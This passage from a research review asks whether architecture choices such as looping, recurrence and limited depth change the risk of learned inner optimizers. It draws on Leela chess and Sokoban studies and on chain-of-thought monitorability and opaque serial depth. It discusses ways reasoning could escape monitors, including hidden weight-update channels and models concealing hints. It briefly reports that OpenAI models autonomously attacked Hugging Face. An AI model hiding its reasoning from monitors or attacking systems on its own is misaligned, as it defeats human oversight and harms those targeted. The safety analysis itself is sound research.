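Leela also contains a repeated step of the kind that, according to the argument from loops, is hard to learn. Of its 360 attention heads, 78 follow the possible moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and these heads are spread fairly evenly across the layers. When the researchers blocked information about the consequences of the third move in the heads for the matching piece, Leela's confidence in the correct move fell sharply in 60% of the puzzles. Training therefore produced similar operations many times over, using about a fifth of the heads.

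But Leela's input and training both made this easier. The input encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square, so the network did not have to learn how the pieces move. Leela also learned from the results of an external search, so its training rewarded it for predicting what a search would find. Training on ordinary text rewards a language model much less for this kind of prediction.

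Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found traces of moves up to the seventh, which seems to be near Leela's limit. He also found signs that Leela considers more than one line of play. When he corrupted the squares that mattered for one line, Leela often chose the other. But the effects varied a lot between types of position. Interventions on the opponent's replies also had little direct effect, which is odd for a search, because a search has to account for those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

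A successful look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded Leela's preferred move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Signs of look-ahead also appeared in these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. The last layers tend to favour safe moves, and when the researchers pushed the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on Leela's choice, which fits a mixture of search and heuristics better than a single optimizer in control.

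Leela also doesn't seem to repeat the same step at each layer. The middle layers rank the possible moves in an order almost unrelated to the final one, and more than half of the gain in playing strength comes from the last three layers. A network that applied the same step 15 times would probably improve more evenly.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer is a recurrent transformer that runs one block repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained looped transformers on linear regression, regression in which only a few inputs matter, decision trees and small neural networks. The looped transformers performed about as well as standard ones with fewer weights. The training method encourages predictions that improve or settle as the number of loops grows, as an iterative algorithm's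 answers should.

Sharing weights also has a drawback, because a loop has to use the same step size every time. In the worked example from the first section, the loss is about seven times as steep in one direction as in another. Two separate layers could take gradient steps of sizes 0.38 and 2.62. The first step would remove the error in the steep direction and the second the error in the flat one, so the network would reach the exact answer, w = (2, 1). Ahn and colleagues' deep linear transformers, whose layers had separate weights, did learn steps of different sizes. A loop's best single step size, 0.67, leaves about 75% of the error after one step and 56% after two. The loop can compensate by running longer, which needs no extra weights. After 20 repetitions, about 0.3% of the error would remain.

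A looped transformer can also learn a better step. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) that, after training on linear regression, a block that runs L times performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Its preconditioner is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, so one step size suits all directions. Ahn and colleagues' result for ordinary deep transformers was weaker, so weight sharing seems to make it easier to prove what a transformer learns, and perhaps easier for the transformer to learn it. Both results are for regression problems, so they do not show that a looped transformer would learn to search.

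### Likelier, cheaper or easier to detect

Recurrence makes planning easier to learn in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained the recurrent network DRC(3,3) and a ResNet with the same settings, which they had tuned on both networks. The table shows the percentage of medium-difficulty levels each network solved.

| Training steps | ResNet, 3.07 million weights | DRC(3,3), 1.29 million weights |
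|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 59.4 | 76.6 |

DRC has less than half as many weights as the ResNet, but it did better after 500 million steps than the ResNet did after two billion. The argument from loops suggests that this advantage comes from reusing weights within a move. But it could also come from memory, since DRC carries its plan from one move to the next, while the ResNet starts again each time.

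Different versions of DRC help to separate these explanations. DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) all perform nine layers of computation per move, but with nine, three and one sets of weights respectively. DRC(1,9) did worst, though it should have done best if repeating the same weights within a move were the main advantage. Guez and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended slightly ahead on medium levels, with 94% against 91.5%. Bush and colleagues trained DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) for 100 million steps, after which DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of ordinary levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. Both formed plans that the researchers could alter. Memory between moves may therefore matter more than repetition within a move. But DRC(1,9) also has far fewer weights than DRC(9,1), so its poor results may only reflect its size.

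There is little evidence that recurrence makes planning more likely. In these studies, researchers found plans or look-ahead in both the feedforward and the recurrent networks they examined. However, the studies used Sokoban and difficult chess positions, which strongly reward planning. Tasks that a network could also solve with simple rules of thumb would better test how readily each architecture learns to plan, but the published comparisons do not vary whether such rules are enough.

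Recurrence makes planning easier to detect. Researchers can give a recurrent network extra time, see whether it plays better, and watch its plan develop. Extra time doesn't help a ResNet, because it repeats the same calculation for the same board. The repeated filters of DRC's three layers are also easier to analyse than 24 blocks with separate weights. A feedforward network could plan just as well without showing any of the behaviour that made researchers suspect that DRC plans.

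None of these studies changes only whether the layers share weights while keeping the task and network size fixed. They also don't look for plans in networks with linear attention or state-space layers, so we don't know whether the differences found in regression matter for planning. A better test would train convolutional networks of equal depth on Sokoban, erase their memory after every move, and share weights between layers in only half of the networks. Shared layers would have to be wider to keep the total number of weights equal, and wider layers do more computation, so a second comparison would need to match computation instead. If the networks with shared weights formed plans earlier in both comparisons, or on levels that simple rules could also solve, the argument from loops would have much more direct support.

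## Can the choice of architecture reduce the risk?

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network might pursue an objective that matches the training objective only on the training data. If some architectures rarely learn to optimize, developers could avoid part of this risk by choosing one of them, and they could make that choice before paying for training.

### What Hubinger and colleagues expected

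*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (part of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) gives several reasons why architecture should affect whether training produces an inner optimizer. When training can find a wider range of algorithms in an architecture, one of them is more likely to be an optimizer. The paper therefore names recurrent networks and neural Turing machines (networks with a separate memory that they learn to read and write) as likely candidates. Memory also makes slow procedures such as search practical, because a network that can store intermediate results doesn't have to finish a computation before it produces its next output.

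Hubinger and colleagues also consider inductive bias, an architecture's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others. A search algorithm is a compact way to store a complicated policy. For example, a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of all the turns in one very long maze. Sharing weights and keeping the network small push training towards compact solutions, and therefore favour optimizers. Penalising running time has the opposite effect, because a network that has stored good rules can answer faster than one that has to search. They conjecture that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Their reasoning suggests using wide, shallow networks that share few weights, because these have plenty of room for stored rules and few consecutive steps in which to search, though they don't recommend a design themselves.

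Programmers could also build an optimizer into the system, such as the tree search used in chess programs. The network would then gain less from learning its own.

Critics doubted that most tasks require search. With enough weights and training, a network might play chess very well by rules of thumb, and then there would be no optimizer for an architecture to suppress. One counterexample is a game in which players take turns adding A or B to a string of text. After each turn, a computer replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled code that nobody can predict without computing it. The first bit of the tenth hash determines who wins. No rule of thumb works, so a player must try out possible continuations. A network too shallow to compute several hashes in a row could not do this in one forward pass. The architecture would therefore determine whether the network can search in this game, but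 few real tasks are like it.

Another objection is that search works well only for a system that knows its options, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. Learning this may be harder than learning to search, and probably depends more on the training data than on the architecture.

### Four premises

The case for choosing an architecture as a safety measure depends on four claims. The table lists evidence that would support or refute each one.

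| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Some architectures learn inner optimizers less readily than others | Where simple rules and search both work, one design keeps to the rules and another of equal size learns to search | All designs learn to search equally often |
| The difference survives scale and tuning | The ranking stays the same at several sizes, with each design tuned only for its training loss | The gap shrinks as models grow or train for longer |
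| The architecture suppresses the dangerous kind of optimization | A design learns from examples as well as others do but plans less | Networks that fit regressions poorly still form plans |
| Developers can bear the cost | The design matches its competitors at a similar price | Developers add other layers to restore what the design lacks |

The claim that architectures differ has the best support. Small networks of different designs varied widely in how readily they learned in context when memorising would also work. But this learning involved copying a label from the context, which is not optimization. In the planning studies, researchers found plans in both recurrent and feedforward networks but did not test tasks that simple rules could also solve.

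The differences are less likely to survive scale and tuning. On Omniglot, the GRU usually failed but did well in its best run, and a transformer trained four times as long learned the weighting that Mamba-2 had found sooner. Companies tune and train their models far more than these researchers did. But they tune for performance, so a difference that doesn't affect performance could persist unnoticed.

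The claim that architecture can reduce the dangerous kind of inner optimization has the least support. Nearly all comparisons of architectures measure regression, copying or lookup, while the safety worry is about planning. Even within in-context learning, an architecture can do well on one task and badly on another. RetNet came second on regression but almost never learned in context on Omniglot. An architecture that discourages regression solvers may therefore do nothing to discourage planners. Partial suppression could even make matters worse. Some critics of Hubinger and colleagues expect trained systems to have broad abilities without any single objective, much as people change their minds about what they want. If an architecture produced a system like that instead of an optimizer with one clear objective, researchers would have no single objective to find and check.

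If each of the four claims has a 70% chance of being true given the previous ones, the whole argument has only a 24% chance. But not every proposal needs all four claims. A design that made optimization easier to see would help even if it did not make optimization rarer.

### Removing loops and limiting depth

The most direct proposal is to avoid the features that Hubinger and colleagues associate with inner optimizers, mainly recurrence and long chains of computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result from complexity theory that offers some support. The result concerns planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose effects are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, a circuit cannot solve this problem in general if its depth grows only with the logarithm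 of the problem's size. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

That result concerns the hardest cases of ever larger problems, and it doesn't rule out a good deal of ordinary planning. Leela's 15-layer chess network contained traces of upcoming moves, up to the seventh. In Sokoban, the ResNet learned more slowly than the recurrent DRC and showed fewer outward signs of planning, but it planned too. Removing recurrence might therefore delay planning and make it harder to detect.

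Giving up loops would also require more computation. Kahn (2026), reporting in *Fortune* on the design of OpenAI's model Astra, wrote that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation in some studies. At those rates, a developer that gave up loops would need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance. A ban on every kind of recurrence would also rule out the linear attention and state-space layers that many companies now use to process long texts with less computation.

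Limiting depth alone would hurt performance less, because a developer can make a shallow network wider. Performance would drop most on problems that need many consecutive steps, and the model would have to write out more of those steps.

### Building in an objective

Engineers could instead give the network an optimizer that they can inspect. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a built-in optimizer might keep the network from learning another one but would not improve the objective. This limits the benefit if the danger lies in the objective rather than the search algorithm. Programmers would at least know where to look for the objective, which would be hard to find among the weights of a large LSTM that had learned to optimize by itself.

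MesaNet is the most developed language model of this type, but its regression solvers cannot replace a planner. Leela is a fairer test of the proposal because it has a built-in search that normally runs alongside its neural network. The network still learned to look ahead, and training on the search's results probably encouraged this. Leela is only one system with an unusual training method, but it shows that a built-in optimizer does not always stop a network from learning its own.

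MesaNet's drawbacks are moderate, mainly extra computation and weaker recall than a transformer's. Other built-in optimizers raise a new safety problem. Test-time training layers change some of their own weights by gradient descent as they process input. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) write in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a model could use these weight changes to pass information from its last layer back to its first in a form that people cannot read. They are most concerned about versions in which an outer round of training optimizes the network to make useful updates to itself. Researchers do not know what such a layer stores, even though they know its update rule completely.

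### Making models write out long reasoning

The third proposal is to let models optimize but try to keep the process visible. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a transformer has to do this for hard tasks. In a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token that the model has written, which people can read.

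Written reasoning has already proved useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantify the argument with a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing text or another intermediate result that people can interpret. They break the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and count operations that can run in parallel as a single step. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂ n steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

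Their simplest example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a nonlinear function. The second takes four steps, a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a nonlinear function. The output takes three steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which brings the total to nine. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion.

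The table below shows how depth grows in different designs, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, D the network's width, T the number of tokens and K the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The example has 64 layers, a width of 4,096, 65,536 tokens and 1,000 unwritten reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) | 1,792 |
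| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 787,200 |
| Latent reasoning | K·L(log T + log D) | 1,792,000 |
| Memory of activations that lasts across conversations | no limit in terms of L, T and D | none |

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as its next input instead of turning them into a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures" to keep reasoning readable.

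However, the figure for recurrent networks is far too high for Mamba and DeltaNet, because their recurrences are linear. If one step is h₁ = ah₀ + b and the next is h₂ = ch₁ + d, the two combine into h₂ = cah₀ + (cb + d), which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore merge the steps in pairs and cover 65,536 tokens in 16 rounds. The nonlinear updates of an LSTM do not merge this way. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba and DeltaNet as moderate increases in depth. Hubinger and colleagues' concern about recurrent networks thus applies much more to the older designs than to the ones companies now use.

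Looped transformers lie in between. Running the whole network k times per token multiplies its depth by k, so a model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary one with 120 layers. Developers can add loops without adding weights. In some designs, depth also grows with the number of tokens. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes one in which part of the network passes its final state to the next token. If that part has 30 blocks, the longest path after a thousand tokens runs through 30,000 blocks. Zhang has not yet established whether this improves reasoning.

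Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also make the rules more exact. They count a token as readable if the model learned it from human-made text or other media, its developers did not add symbols without a human meaning, and they did not train the model to use tokens as a code for something else. For a standard transformer with width d and sequence length S, the depth is then roughly

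L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The example above comes to 64 × 81 = 5,184. Doubling the number of layers doubles this figure, but doubling the width adds only 5%. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLP blocks, already do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 4,096 steps for such a model with 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them in use at a time, and 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model with 12 billion. Companies adopted these models for their economy, but they also resemble the wide, shallow networks that the reasoning about inductive bias favours.

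The measure is practical because anyone who knows the design and the training plan can calculate it before training starts. But it only gives an upper limit on what a model could compute without writing. It does not show how much of that capacity the model uses, or whether its written reasoning is honest. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes the model's text hard to understand.

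Direct tests of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what led to its answer, have had mixed results. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in two small models, put a hint in the question, and checked whether the written reasoning disclosed using it. On three of eight tasks, more loops reduced disclosure, but only when the prompt had told the models to hide the hint. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. These models normally run four loops, so some of the effect at six or eight may come from running them outside their normal setting. In general, looped models were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

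*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written with latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering. The monitor's performance depended more on the task and on its access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes monitoring failures in four models, even though they needed their written reasoning to reach the answer.

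This proposal needs the fewest assumptions of the three, because it can work even if architectures do not differ in how readily they learn inner optimization. It does little about plans short enough to fit into one forward pass. Its main drawback is that it requires more computation than looped and latent designs would, and the drawback will grow if those designs also turn out to reason better.

### The effect of data and training

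All three proposals could fail because the architecture matters less than what the network learns from. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of why varied data favours inner optimization. Suppose the training data contain N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training can do a total amount P of optimization. Producing a network that does an amount x of optimization itself, each time it runs, uses up f(x) of this total. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, while the network can direct all its own effort at the situation it is in. The optimization that each situation receives is

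(P − f(x))/N + x

and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible. They leave f open. If f(x) = cx², where c is larger for architectures in which an optimizer is harder to learn, the best x is N/(2c), as long as f(x) stays below P. With N = 4 and c = 1, the network does 2 units of optimization. An architecture with c = 4 cuts this to 0.5, but data with 16 kinds of situation bring it back to 2. In this model, more varied data can cancel any advantage of the architecture, and language models train on text about almost everything.

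The model is crude, and critics objected that f should depend on the data, because a network needs to know a lot about a situation before it can search for good actions in it. But experiments support the same conclusion. On Omniglot, no architecture learned in context when the examples in the sequence were useless, and several switched from memorising to in-context learning when the data made the examples useful more often.

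Written reasoning may also become less revealing without any change of architecture. In their study of looped models, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that more capable models tend to be harder to monitor, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes and need less text to recover from them. If so, limiting depth will not be enough to keep reasoning readable, because better training can make a model more capable at the same depth. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a looped model may need to write fewer steps because it does more computation before each token, but that making a model larger would have the same effect.

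Training can also help oversight. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), extra training largely restored the monitorability of models that had lost it, and made the behaviour of models that had not lost it easier to predict from their reasoning. A company can apply such training without changing the model's architecture.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to suppress in-context optimizers. Language models are useful largely because people can give them a new task by describing it or showing a few examples. Models with an architecture that was bad at this would sell poorly, and engineers know how to repair such weaknesses. Adding a single attention layer was enough to restore retrieval in a stack of Mamba layers, and current hybrids routinely combine the two kinds of layer. A safety benefit that depends on what one layer type cannot do would probably disappear when developers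 combine it with another type.

### What developers have chosen

No developer seems to have chosen an architecture to make inner optimization less likely. Among researchers, Tian and colleagues came closest when they designed GRIL so that its algorithm would be known, but they did not try to prevent it from learning other algorithms. MesaNet was designed to improve sequence models and to test a hypothesis about transformers.

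Some developers consider readable reasoning when they choose an architecture. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises that until interpretability methods offer similar insight, companies should prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, all else equal. Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping in part of its model GPT-6 Astra but said it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still mean two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models.

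Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might loop much further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Redwood Research (2026) wants companies to report regularly how much unwritten reasoning and communication their architectures allow, and to have outsiders verify the reports.

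Any such standard could either require a result, such as sufficient monitorability, or restrict the design. One participant in the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in activations that people cannot read) argues for restricting the design. Once a company has trained an expensive model, anyone who wants to hold it back has to win an argument about ambiguous test results, despite pressure to release it. A rule about architecture moves the decision to before the model exists. But a rule against neuralese restricts only what passes from one forward pass to the next, so it would still allow a network that plans within a single pass.
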